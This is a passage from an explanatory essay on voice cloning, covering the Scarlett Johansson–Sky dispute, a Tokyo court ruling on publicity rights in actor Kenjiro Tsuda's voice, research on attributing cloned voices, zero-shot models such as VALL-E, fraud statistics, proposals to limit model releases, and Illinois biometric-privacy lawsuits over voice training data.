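A week later Johansson published a statement. She said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined for personal reasons, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She called Sky "eerily similar" to her voice, and her lawyers had written to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made Sky. OpenAI suspended Sky. Altman apologised for not communicating better but denied that the company had meant the voice to resemble hers.

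In *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of a different professional actress, whom it wouldn't name for privacy reasons. Casting directors had received more than 400 submissions, and OpenAI had recorded the five actors it chose in June and July 2023. It said Altman had later approached Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. The Washington Post reviewed casting documents and the actress's early voice tests, which sounded identical to Sky. Her agent told the paper that nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to the actress.

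So OpenAI very likely recorded a different actress, with her agreement, before Altman approached Johansson. The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026) describes Sky as a voice released after Johansson declined to take part. That's accurate, but it could suggest that OpenAI sought a substitute after she refused, which doesn't fit these dates.

OpenAI may still have picked this actress out of 400 because she sounded like the voice in *Her*. Altman's post makes that a reasonable suspicion, but he may simply have liked the film and wanted its star as well. No court examined either explanation.

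Sky's resemblance to Johansson is, by itself, weak evidence that OpenAI imitated her. NPR asked a laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 actresses, and the software rated Johansson closer to Sky than 98% of them. But it often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell even closer, and OpenAI isn't suspected of imitating Russell.

### The Tokyo ruling

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese actor known for his deep voice, especially as the sorcerer Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Between July 2024 and September 2025, an anonymous TikTok account posted 188 videos about urban legends and the occult, narrated in a voice like his. The videos averaged about 1.47 million views each, according to Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026). The account called itself "Nanami", and its profile picture resembled the character.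 Tsuda's lawyers estimated that the account earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month (roughly $3,000 to $4,700).

Tsuda sued TikTok's operator in November 2025 to have the videos removed. He relied on unfair competition law and on *publicity rights*, which protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity. In Japan, these rights come from court decisions rather than statutes. The main decision is a 2012 Supreme Court case about magazine photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady.

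TikTok replied that the narrator had a "generic male voice". It also pointed to a website where the uploader had said the AI was trained on a friend's voice (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). TikTok questioned whether Tsuda was nationally famous and said it had only hosted other people's creative work.

On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held, for the first time in Japan, that publicity rights can protect a voice. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026) explains that the protection applies when a voice has the power to attract customers. Using such a voice without permission, with the obvious intention of exploiting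 its commercial appeal, infringes the right.

Tsuda still lost because the court refused to order the removal of videos that were already gone. The uploader had deleted the account around the end of May, and TikTok said its servers had automatically erased the data about a month later, according to TBS News Dig, a Japanese broadcaster's news site. Tsuda's lawyer said the ruling "ended up making both sides look victorious".

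Press reports disagree about what the court decided. Yamaguchi's report suggests that the judge found the account had infringed Tsuda's rights. Tech Times UK says the court never decided whether these videos infringed them, or even whether the voice was a clone of his. The Tech Times UK account seems safer, because the court could dismiss the claim without settling either question.

That leaves the story about the friend unresolved. If it's true and the friend agreed to the training, he has no complaint, but his consent doesn't resolve Tsuda's. The standard the court described depends on what the uploader meant to exploit, and an uploader who used the name and face of Tsuda's best-known character can't easily claim that the resemblance was an accident. If the uploader had used the same voice under a neutral name, Tsuda would have had a much weaker case.

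An advisory body to Japan's Justice Ministry said in August that companies developing or supplying generative AI could also share responsibility for infringements, according to the South Korean site iNews24. The body's guidelines aren't binding.

In 2025, independent musicians sued Suno, a company whose software generates songs, alleging that it had misused their voices as well as copied their songs. No trial has tested these claims. Even if Suno had trained its software on their voices, the Tokyo standard wouldn't help such musicians much if nobody could recognise them in the songs that Suno's customers make.

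### Can software tell whose voice it is?

Courts could avoid much of this argument if software could reliably identify whose voice was cloned. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this on 1,168 Japanese voice actors, using about 63 hours of speech, mostly demo recordings from their agencies' websites.

The obvious method is to compute a speaker embedding for the suspect recording, compare it with an average embedding for each actor on a list, and name the closest actor if the similarity passes a threshold. Kato used real speech to set the threshold at the point where the system wrongly rejects the right actor as often as it wrongly accepts another.

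Trained actors' voices are hard to tell apart even without cloning. In a test where every speaker was one of 497 known actors, the best combination of general encoders picked the wrong person for 2.6% of real clips. The error rate rose to 13.0% when the matching samples had to come from a different recording. Each actor performs in many styles, so two clips of the same person can differ more than clips of two different people.

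Kato then cloned the voices of 120 listed actors and 65 unlisted freelancers, and compared the clones with the voices of about 1,100 listed actors. The table shows the results for clones made with Seed-VC, a program that converts one person's speech into another's voice. One encoder was trained on English speech and the other on Japanese voice acting.

| Test | English encoder | Voice-actor encoder |
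|---|---|---|
| Clone of a listed actor passes the threshold for that actor | 68.2% | 81.8% |
| Clone of a listed actor points to a different actor | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Clone of an unlisted person points to a listed actor | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Real speech of an unlisted person points to a listed actor | 48.9% | 17.5% |
| Voice invented from a text description points to a listed actor | 16.7% | 11.7% |

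The fourth row shows that cloning isn't the main cause of the false accusations, since the freelancers' real voices led to about as many. The last row covers 60 voices that Kato generated with another program from written descriptions rather than recordings. Several still matched a real actor. The program's makers don't disclose its training data, so a few of these voices might be partial copies, but the two encoders never flagged the same voice, which makes coincidence more likely.

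A stricter threshold falsely accuses fewer people but misses more victims. With the English encoder, Kato could cut false accusations from 19.0% to 0.3%, but the system then recognised only 14.2% of the cloned actors. The voice-actor encoder recognised 57.1% of them with almost no false accusations.

In most lawsuits one person claims the voice is theirs, so the software only has to compare two voices, but it can still match them wrongly. A clone matched a randomly chosen actor whose voice had not been cloned 2.8% of the time with the voice-actor encoder and 10.1% with the English one. The actor most likely to sue is the one the clone most resembles, and for that actor the false match rate was between 8% and 43%.

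These figures come from a bare similarity test that no court or platform uses in this form, and a system with stronger safeguards could do better. But they are strong evidence against letting software remove voices automatically. Kato recommends using the software to flag recordings for people to review. Reviewers could see from the real donor's licence where a voice came from, but listeners might still mistake it for someone else's. The company may also have promised to keep the donor's name secret, as OpenAI did.

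Kato also admits that the actors "did not consent to being cloned", but never released the clones, reported only overall rates, and offered to remove any actor's data on request. Japanese copyright law allows some copying for data analysis, but Kato acknowledges that this doesn't settle the actors' other rights. The consent problem is worse for the better encoder, whose makers reportedly trained it on clips from commercial visual novels without the actors' consent.

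Kato's clones probably did almost no harm, and the results may help voice actors. Still, like the owner of the borrowed car, the actors can complain even if they lost nothing. Asking all 1,168 for permission to measure their public recordings might have been impractical. Asking the 185 people whose voices Kato cloned would have been much easier, and the test would have been useful even if only some of them had agreed.

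### Whose voice is it?

Johansson has a strong interest in people not thinking she voices ChatGPT. People who thought so would assume she had endorsed a company she had turned down, and might blame her for what ChatGPT said. Tsuda has a similar interest, and he could also lose income, because someone running an account who can use his voice for free has no reason to hire him.

The actress who voiced Sky also has a strong interest. If Johansson could veto every voice that resembled hers, the actress would need a stranger's permission to do her own job. It would be wrong for her to lose that freedom only because Johansson is more famous. If she read audiobooks, nobody would tell her to stop because her voice reminded some listeners of Johansson.

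The actress who voiced Sky has no right to let a company present her as Johansson. Her interests and Johansson's therefore conflict less than the dispute suggests, and the problem is to find a rule that separates selling your own voice from selling someone else's.

Commercial use is a poor test of whether a voice wrongs the person it sounds like. The actress behind "Sky" sold her voice and, on OpenAI's account, did nothing wrong. Someone who fakes a politician's confession for fun makes no money but clearly wrongs him. Profit is more useful for deciding how much an infringer should pay.

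Audience confusion is a better test, since impersonation does much of its harm by misleading listeners. But the result depends heavily on who is listening. Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a streamer who performs as an animated character. When they compared the streamer's voice with a different person's, 56% accepted the two as the same speaker. The experiment used only one streamer and one trial per condition, so the exact figure means little. But if regular viewers make this mistake, a rule against any confusion would put many honest sound-alikes out of work. It would also miss imitators who don't fool their audience. Many viewers of the "Nanami" TikTok account may have known that Tsuda wasn't narrating its ghost stories, and watched because the voice sounded like his.

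Intent explains the outcome of most of these cases. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial. After her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a US appeals court held that Midler could sue. The backing singer's consent made no difference to Midler's claim. If OpenAI's account is true, Sky differs because nobody asked the actress to imitate anyone.

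What matters is the intention of whoever chooses and presents the voice. Suppose a company auditions 400 actresses and picks the one who sounds most like a star who turned it down. The actress is speaking naturally, but the company is doing what Ford's agency did, with less coaching. The company's intention is hard to prove, although casting notes, rejected offers and a chief executive's posts can help.

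Intending to profit from someone's fame doesn't by itself make an imitation wrong. A comedian who sells tickets to his Tsuda impression does this, and a court that applied the Tokyo standard literally might stop him. Yet he seems to do nothing wrong, because his audience knows who is speaking and the joke is about Tsuda. An imitation is wrong when the imitator intends listeners to mistake the voice for the real person's, or uses it to replace work that person would otherwise sell. By this test, the account would still be in the wrong if Tsuda's allegations are true.

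A company that learns that users mistake its voice donor for someone famous should tell them plainly that she isn't, even if nobody intended the confusion. If OpenAI's account is true, a clear notice would have been fairer to the actress who voiced Sky than withdrawing her voice, although Altman's post had made such a notice harder to believe.

The Tokyo standard also protects only voices that attract customers, which leaves out nearly everyone who isn't a performer. Donors face a more immediate problem, because a company can drop a voice to end a dispute even when the donor did nothing wrong. An actress could ask for a clause guaranteeing her full payment if that happens, and a company that had chosen her honestly would have little reason to refuse.

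## Voice cloning from a few seconds of speech: harm to people who were never asked

Kenjiro Tsuda is famous enough for a court to protect his voice. Most people whose voices criminals copy aren't famous, and they never gave a developer any recordings. They are exposed because a base model learns to copy voices in general, and can do so from speakers who all agreed to take part.

### How VALL-E copied strangers

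In January 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft described VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. This early zero-shot system needed only three seconds of speech to imitate someone who was not in its training data. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English from about 7,000 speakers, at least a hundred times as much speech as earlier systems had used.

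The speakers were audiobook narrators. *VALL-E 2* (2024), which describes the next version of the system, traces their recordings to LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud and put the results in the public domain. The volunteers had given about the broadest permission possible, but many gave it years before a voice could be cloned from a short clip.

VALL-E predicts sound in much the way a chatbot predicts text:

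1. A compression program turns audio into codes. Each second becomes 75 frames, and each frame has eight codes from lists of 1,024, so a ten-second clip becomes a grid of 750 by 8.
2. In training, the model gets the text of a recording and the codes for its opening, and predicts the codes that follow. The speaker stays the same throughout, so the model predicts better if it keeps to her voice.
3. To clone a stranger, the user supplies a three-second clip of her, its transcript and a new sentence. The model continues as if she had gone on talking.
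4. A decoder turns the predicted codes back into sound.

Training adjusts the model to maximise p(C | x, C̃), where x is the text, C̃ the codes of the clip and C the codes of the speech to be produced. To clone the stranger's voice, the user supplies her C̃. By then, training on the donors' recordings has already shaped p.

One experiment supports this division of labour. When Wang and colleagues removed the clip from the first of the model's two prediction stages, the output's similarity to the target speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236. None of the test speakers had been in the training data. A second test compared VALL-E with the older YourTTS on 108 speakers who were new to VALL-E, though YourTTS had trained on 97 of them. Given ten-second clips, VALL-E still copied them better, scoring 0.484 against 0.394, so staying out of the training data would have done little to protect these people.

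### Systems available now

Later systems are trained on far more speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that also clones a voice from three seconds of speech. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model from Zyphra, a company in San Francisco.

| | VALL-E (January 2023) | Qwen3-TTS (January 2026) | ZONOS3-Mini (November 2026) |
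|---|---|---|---|
| Training speech | 60,000 hours | Over 5 million hours | 6.1 million hours |
| Clip | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 to 60 seconds in training |
| Similarity of clones | 0.580 | 0.775 to 0.829 in English, depending on the version | 81.2 out of 100 |
| Similarity of two real recordings of one person | 0.754 | Not given | 73.8 out of 100 |
| Weights | Microsoft kept them | Free to download, including for commercial use | Free to download |

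Each system's developers used different scoring software and test clips, so the scores in one column can't be compared with those in another. On its own test, Qwen3-TTS beat a commercial ElevenLabs model in all ten languages. In English, Qwen3-TTS scored at least 0.775 and the ElevenLabs model scored 0.613.

On clean read speech, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored higher than real recordings for similarity to the speaker. A clone is built to match one particular clip, while a person sounds different from one recording to the next, so the higher score doesn't mean the clones sounded more like the speakers than the speakers themselves do. Late in training, Zyphra also rewarded the model for doing well on the same scoring software, though that stage raised the average only from 79.8 to 81.2. On everyday recordings, real voices scored slightly higher than the clones, at 79.3 against 77.3.

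ZONOS3-Mini's small size may be more worrying. A compressed version takes up 0.66 gigabytes. On a Google Pixel 9 phone, the model starts producing speech in under 0.8 seconds and generates it fast enough to play in real time. Zyphra published the training code as well as the weights, so people can run the model themselves, without a company that could refuse a clip or check a script.

Finding out whether voice clones fool people requires tests with human listeners, because software scores can't settle it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners pairs of clips. Listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time. A mother who hears what sounds like her daughter crying over a bad phone line will probably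 be worse at detecting a clone.

### What people do with the copies

Arshad (2026) reports such a case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The victims were the daughter, whose voice the scammers copied, and the mother, who heard it. The scam did not require either of them to have given anyone a recording for training.

Nobody has a good count of such cases. The FBI first reported AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025, which list 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that these figures cover every complaint that "contained references to artificial intelligence", so they include fake profiles and forged documents. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*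 attributes about $632 million of the losses to investment scams, which leaves about $261 million for everything else, including calls from supposed relatives in distress.

These figures are probably too low, because many victims don't report the scam or never learn that the voice was synthetic. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025, more than four times the losses in federal complaint data. If the same gap applied to the $261 million, the true figure would be around $1 billion, and cloned voices would account for an unknown share of it.

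On the other hand, scammers were already impersonating people successfully before AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) says people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Presumably, most of these scams didn't need a cloned voice, and some that used one would have gone ahead without it. The harm added by cloning is therefore smaller than the total losses from scams that used it.

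Evidence on sexual imagery is somewhat better, because researchers have surveyed people directly instead of waiting for complaints. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share it. A study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the children's network ECPAT, which UNICEF publicised in February 2026, found that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The figures from both studies depend on what people know and will admit, and a child may never see the image.

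Victims of image generators are in the same position as victims of voice cloning. The model learned what bodies look like from other people's photographs, and the face came from one ordinary picture of the victim.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. A country has 100 million people. A company trains a voice model on 7,000 of them, who all give valid consent, and publishes the weights. Criminals then use it to clone the voices of 1,000 people a year, whom they choose at random. The number of donors they can be expected to pick is

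1,000 × 7,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.07 a year,

or roughly one donor every 14 years. Nearly all the victims are people the company never had any reason to ask.

Criminals prefer victims who have recordings online and relatives with savings, so their choice isn't random. A narrator has hours of recordings online, but even if each donor were 100 times as likely to be picked as anyone else, donors would make up only about 7 of the 1,000 victims.

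Suppose each cloned voice costs someone $10,000. A donor's own chance of having her voice cloned is about 1 in 100,000 a year, so her expected loss is ten cents a year. If the company offers her $200, she has no selfish reason to refuse. All 7,000 donors can reason this way without misunderstanding anything, and the country still loses a total of $10 million a year.

A donor who wants to protect other people from voice cloning can't do much either, because her recordings are on average 1/7,000 of the total. When Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without ten of its speakers, how well it copied other people hardly changed.

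A mass refusal would have to be enormous to stop models from cloning voices well. OmniVoice, another recent system, trained on 581,000 hours of open data, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what ZONOS3-Mini used, yet OmniVoice scored 83.1 on Zyphra's own similarity test, against 81.2 for ZONOS3-Mini. (OmniVoice also received a transcript of each clip, which may have helped.) *PilotTTS* (2026) reports that its system, trained on about 200,000 hours, had the best similarity among those with published scores on another test. These models differ in design and in how carefully their developers cleaned the data, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how losing nine donors in ten would affect one model, but it suggests that the model could still clone people well.

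*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on collective decisions about data, describes this problem more generally. One person's refusal doesn't change how companies collect data, so people who want leverage have to withhold their data together, in a "data strike". Even a strike would probably fail to prevent voice cloning, because the LibriVox recordings are in the public domain and their narrators can't withdraw them.

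Blaming the donors would be harsh. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm alone. Donating may well be wrong in this way if the donor knows that the company will publish a cloning tool. But the company, unlike any donor, can prevent its model's release with a single decision.

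### A few people's data, everyone's exposure

The idea that a consenting minority can expose everyone else is older than voice cloning. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called it the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). Suppose a fifth of a university's students list their interests and background on a social network. An analyst can learn how these traits correlate among friends, then predict them for students who listed nothing. Once enough students have shared this information, refusing to share it does little to protect the rest.

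Barocas and Nissenbaum were mainly concerned with companies inferring things that a person had kept private. A voice-cloning model usually infers nothing secret, because it can copy a person's voice from her voicemail greeting. Here the minority's recordings teach the model how to clone voices, and that minority can be much smaller than the one needed for inference. In the hypothetical example, it is 0.007% of the population.

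Genetics offers a close parallel. *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) studied 1.28 million people who had joined a consumer DNA database. About 60% of searches for people of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. An investigator can build family trees from such a match and use age and location to narrow the candidates to one person. Erlich and colleagues calculated that a database covering about 2% of a population would contain a match that close for nearly everyone in that population.

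An investigator who uses relatives' DNA to identify an unknown person also needs a sample from that person, just as a voice cloner needs a clip. In both cases, other people's donations give a use to a trace that was once fairly harmless. But DNA donors expose their relatives, who can at least object to them directly, while voice donors expose people they have no connection with.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the *vertical* relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the *horizontal* relations between that person and others like her. In one of her examples, a company learns from photographs of one man's tattoo, and the police use what it learned to judge that another man with a similar tattoo belongs to a gang. Contracts and privacy rights deal with the vertical relation, so better terms for the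 first man won't help the second man, who isn't part of that relation.

Viljoen's theory fits voice cloning well, but her horizontal relations hold between people who share some feature, and for a model trained on millions of hours of speech, that feature is little more than the ability to speak. Small groups can share something more specific. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E copied speakers with varied accents less well, and attributed this to the narrow range of accents in the audiobooks it was trained on. Recordings from a few hundred speakers of a rare dialect might make clones of everyone who speaks it noticeably more accurate. They would also improve dictation software and screen readers for the same people.

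That example shows a limit of all three arguments. They establish that donors can't consent on everyone's behalf, but not that the training is wrong, because strangers can also gain from a donation. Vaccinating a child also affects people who never agreed to it.

### What an aggregate-harm limit has to specify

An *aggregate-harm limit* forbids or restricts training when the expected harm to everyone affected is too great, regardless of who consented. The limit is vague until someone decides whose harm counts, what to compare it with, how much is too much, and who makes that judgment.

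Everyone's harm should count, including the person whose voice a criminal copies, the relative who pays, and the people who start to distrust genuine calls. For each person *i*, let *pᵢ* be the chance of harm if the company goes ahead, *qᵢ* the chance if it doesn't, and *hᵢ* how bad the harm would be. The added harm is then

ΔH = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)hᵢ.

A donor can perhaps waive her own term in this sum, but in the invented example these waivers would remove at most 7,000 of the 100 million terms.

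The comparison is harder when ten companies each publish an equally good model. Criminals who lose one can switch to another, so each company can truthfully claim that its own release adds almost no harm (ΔH is about zero). Yet criminals using the ten models still harm 1,000 people a year. A regulator should therefore assess similar releases together, comparing the harm when companies may publish such models with the harm when they may not.

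Qwen3-TTS is already on people's computers and no regulator can remove it, so a national rule against publishing similar models might now achieve very little. The rule could still matter for capabilities that the next model would make easy for the first time, such as convincing live conversation on a cheap phone.

Any threshold based only on the number of victims would rule out the telephone network. A more sensible rule would require developers to choose a safer version of a project if it keeps most of the benefit, and forbid the project if even its safest version does more harm than good.

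Suppose that in the same invented country, the published model gives a voice to 20,000 people with speech loss. If the company instead hosted the model on its own servers and checked whose voice was being cloned, it would still help 19,900 of them, and the number of victims would fall from 1,000 a year to 100. Publishing the weights would therefore add 900 victims a year to help another 100 people, whom the company could probably reach some other way. Under this rule, the company may train the model and sell access to it but may not publish it, regardless of the 7,000 signatures.

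Hosting has this advantage only if the checks are effective. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four, including Lovo's and ElevenLabs', had no meaningful technical safeguard against cloning someone's voice without permission.

A public body should decide whether a voice-cloning model can be released. It should be able to require tests beforehand, publish its reasons and revise its decisions when better figures arrive. The donors shouldn't decide, since they bear almost none of the risk, and the developer has money at stake. Future victims would be the obvious people to ask, but nobody knows who they are.

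### What research ethics boards leave out

American universities already have institutional review boards to assess risky projects. Under the federal regulations known as the Common Rule, a board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained. But the regulations tell boards to leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

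A board reviewing the invented project would look at the 7,000 donors, who would spend an hour in a recording booth, sign a clear form and face a tiny added risk. The board would properly approve the project. The 1,000 victims a year would fall outside its remit because they would be harmed by applications of the results, yet the board would count the value of the knowledge in the project's favour.

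The rule, which gives a change in public policy as its example of a long-range effect, has a decent reason behind it. Without the rule, a board of local academics could block a study of policing or inheritance because they disliked what politicians might do with the findings. Boards also have no special ability to predict long-range effects.

This defence works for knowledge but less well for trained models. Someone who wants to misuse published weights only has to download them, rather than understand a journal finding and build something from it. The US government accepted a similar distinction in 2012, when it set up a separate review for possible misuse of federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and left the boards' rule unchanged. The same arrangement would make sense for voice models, particularly because many companies train them without federal money and never face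 a board.

### Bans on particular tools

Legislators have sometimes gone further and banned a type of tool. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. In February 2025 the British government introduced a Crime and Policing Bill with a clause that would criminalise making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce sexual images of children. That December the government said it would also ban apps that digitally undress people.

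These are simple aggregate-harm limits. A developer couldn't avoid liability for the British offence by showing that every adult in the training photographs had signed a release. Lawmakers also didn't need to forecast the harm carefully, because a tool made for abusing children has no benefit to weigh against it.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) protects people's voices and makes it unlawful to distribute software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness without permission. A program sold for imitating one particular singer would probably be covered. A general voice model such as ZONOS3-Mini probably wouldn't, since it can read a recipe aloud in its owner's voice as easily as it can fake a kidnapping call. Limits on release seem more appropriate than a ban for tools with this many honest uses.

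### Should developers answer for what criminals do?

Many people would say that only the criminals are responsible, and a defender of Caine's licence might say the same. We don't usually restrict kitchen knives because of stabbings.

This argument has some merit, and the law has moved against misuse. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that automated calls using AI-generated voices need the prior consent of the person being *called*, who is at least someone the call could harm. But a fraudster stealing a pensioner's savings won't ask for consent, and he may well live in a country where the police won't look for him.

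Limiting releases doesn't imply that the developer is as guilty as the fraudster. Pharmacists lock up certain drugs without being accomplices to the people who would misuse them. The case for a limit depends on whether the developer could foresee the harm and how great a burden it would be to prevent it. The harm was foreseeable, because Wang and colleagues named impersonation as a risk of VALL-E in the paper that introduced it, and suggested building a detector for synthetic speech. The burden varies with the measure, since checking whose voice a customer has uploaded is fairly easy, but withholding weights also deprives every honest researcher and hobbyist of them.

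The weak forecasts are a bigger problem for the case for a limit. The best official figure for the United States doesn't separate voice clones from forged documents, the true total could be several times higher, and nobody knows how many of these victims would have lost their money to an ordinary impostor anyway. A regulator using these figures in the formula for ΔH could get almost any answer, and an official who dislikes AI could use the uncertainty to block anything.

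A company that hosts its model for a year can still publish it later if little goes wrong, but it can't take back a model it has published. So when forecasts are poor, there is good reason to start with hosting, set a date for reviewing that restriction and collect better figures in the meantime. The FBI could help a lot by asking victims whether the caller's voice sounded like someone they knew. If the review finds little added harm, the restriction should end. Poor forecasts are a much weaker argument for banning the training itself, since a model that stays on a company's servers can still be switched off.

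Finally, a limit might prevent some people who have lost their speech from getting a synthetic version of their own voice. Someone with motor neurone disease may have time to bank her voice, but a person who has a sudden stroke doesn't. The only recording left may be a few seconds on an answering machine, which can be enough for zero-shot cloning. Hugging Face also mentions benefits for people learning new languages and dialects. Children may benefit too, since *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* used 80 cloned child voices to produce training data for software that transcribes children's speech.

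This is a strong objection to banning zero-shot models, and it also counts somewhat against restricting them to servers. A person who speaks through a device needs it to work in a hospital basement with no signal. She may not want a company to hear everything she says to her husband, and she could lose her voice if that company went bankrupt. Running a model like ZONOS3-Mini on her own phone avoids these problems.

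But she needs only one voice, and the published model can copy anyone's. A manufacturer could sell a device locked to a single voice. A speech therapist would set it up from old recordings after checking whose they are. A skilled engineer could probably extract the weights from the device, so the manufacturer would have to build the voice into the model and leave out the part that processes new recordings.

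## Training on recordings of millions: the voice-data lawsuits and the consent assembly

The narrators whose recordings were used to train VALL-E had at least put them in the public domain. Developers of newer models use far more speech and often don't say whose it is. In October 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it had first trained the speech model behind NotebookLM and other Google products on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data", then on a much smaller set of conversations between voice actors. According to Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), Google has never identified the speakers in the first set or said where it got the recordings.

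To ask everyone in such a collection for consent, a developer would first have to find them, including podcast guests and people who happened to speak in someone else's video. Some people who believe they are in such collections are now suing.

### Nine companies in Chicago

In May 2026, seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators from Illinois began filing lawsuits in federal court in Chicago. Common Dreams lists the defendants as Adobe, Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, who has worked in broadcasting for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They hope to represent everyone in the same position.

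Their main claim relies on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Before a company collects someone's *voiceprint*, it must tell her in writing why it wants it and how long it will keep it, and she must sign a release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs say Google broke five duties, so each plaintiff might get $5,000 to $25,000 under BIPA. They also rely on Illinois laws on publicity rights, consumer fraud and deceptive trade practices. They want the court to make Google name its sources, destroy their voiceprints, and destroy or retrain its models.

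The plaintiffs point out that Google asks for consent when a customer clones a voice. Its Chirp 3 product needs only ten seconds of audio, but the speaker must record a statement agreeing to the cloning. Loevy & Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) draws a similar contrast with Apple's Personal Voice, which lets people bank their own voices. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew they should have asked everyone. This falls short of proof, because a company could honestly believe that a replica requires consent and a base model doesn't.

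The plaintiffs have a better argument about YouTube. They say Google changed YouTube's terms in September 2024 to let itself use uploaded videos for machine learning. But Marin never agreed to those terms for clips that other people uploaded, and someone who uploads an interview can't sign away the guest's rights in her own voice.

Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the cases in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, a post by a company that sells compliance services, gives Google's three main arguments:

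1. Recordings being on the internet doesn't show that Google used them.
2. A model that speaks naturally doesn't show that Google made voiceprints of the plaintiffs.
3. The plaintiffs don't claim that anyone would recognise Google's synthetic voices as theirs.

Apple's lawyers also make the first argument, saying the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", as quoted in The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). The nine cases are before seven judges, and Apple wants one judge to hear them all. None of the judges appears to have ruled on dismissal yet.

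The plaintiffs rely on inference. Marin has thousands of hours of clear studio speech in public archives, which shows that a developer would want her recordings and could easily get them, but not that Google did. Only Google has the records that would settle the question, and the plaintiffs will probably see them only if their case survives. So a person could have a good complaint and no way of discovering it. A rule requiring consent does little for people in that position unless companies must also disclose what they trained on.

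People who sue over facial data have the same problem. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta wants a judge to dismiss a suit about Facebook and Instagram photos, arguing that the plaintiffs can't show it used theirs. Meta also claims an exemption from BIPA because it has a financial services subsidiary, a defense unrelated to consent.

### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

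BIPA lists voiceprints among the data it protects but never defines them. The plaintiffs say theirs are "encoded in the parameters" of Google's models. They cite Google research on a program that turns audio into short codes that preserve how the speaker sounds. But an MP3 also preserves that, and few people would call it a voiceprint. A speaker embedding is a much better candidate, since software can use it to tell people apart. If Google computed an embedding of Marin's voice during training, it may have needed her signature, even if it deleted the embedding and the finished model can't imitate her.

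One ruling helps the plaintiffs on this point. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a case about speech that users sent through Facebook and Messenger, a federal court in California refused in May 2026 to decide for Meta without a trial. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* that a company can be at risk if it processes voice data in a way that could identify someone, even if it never uses the data to do so. The ruling doesn't help the plaintiffs show that Google had their recordings, because Delgado had used Meta's products herself and nobody doubted that Meta had received her voice.

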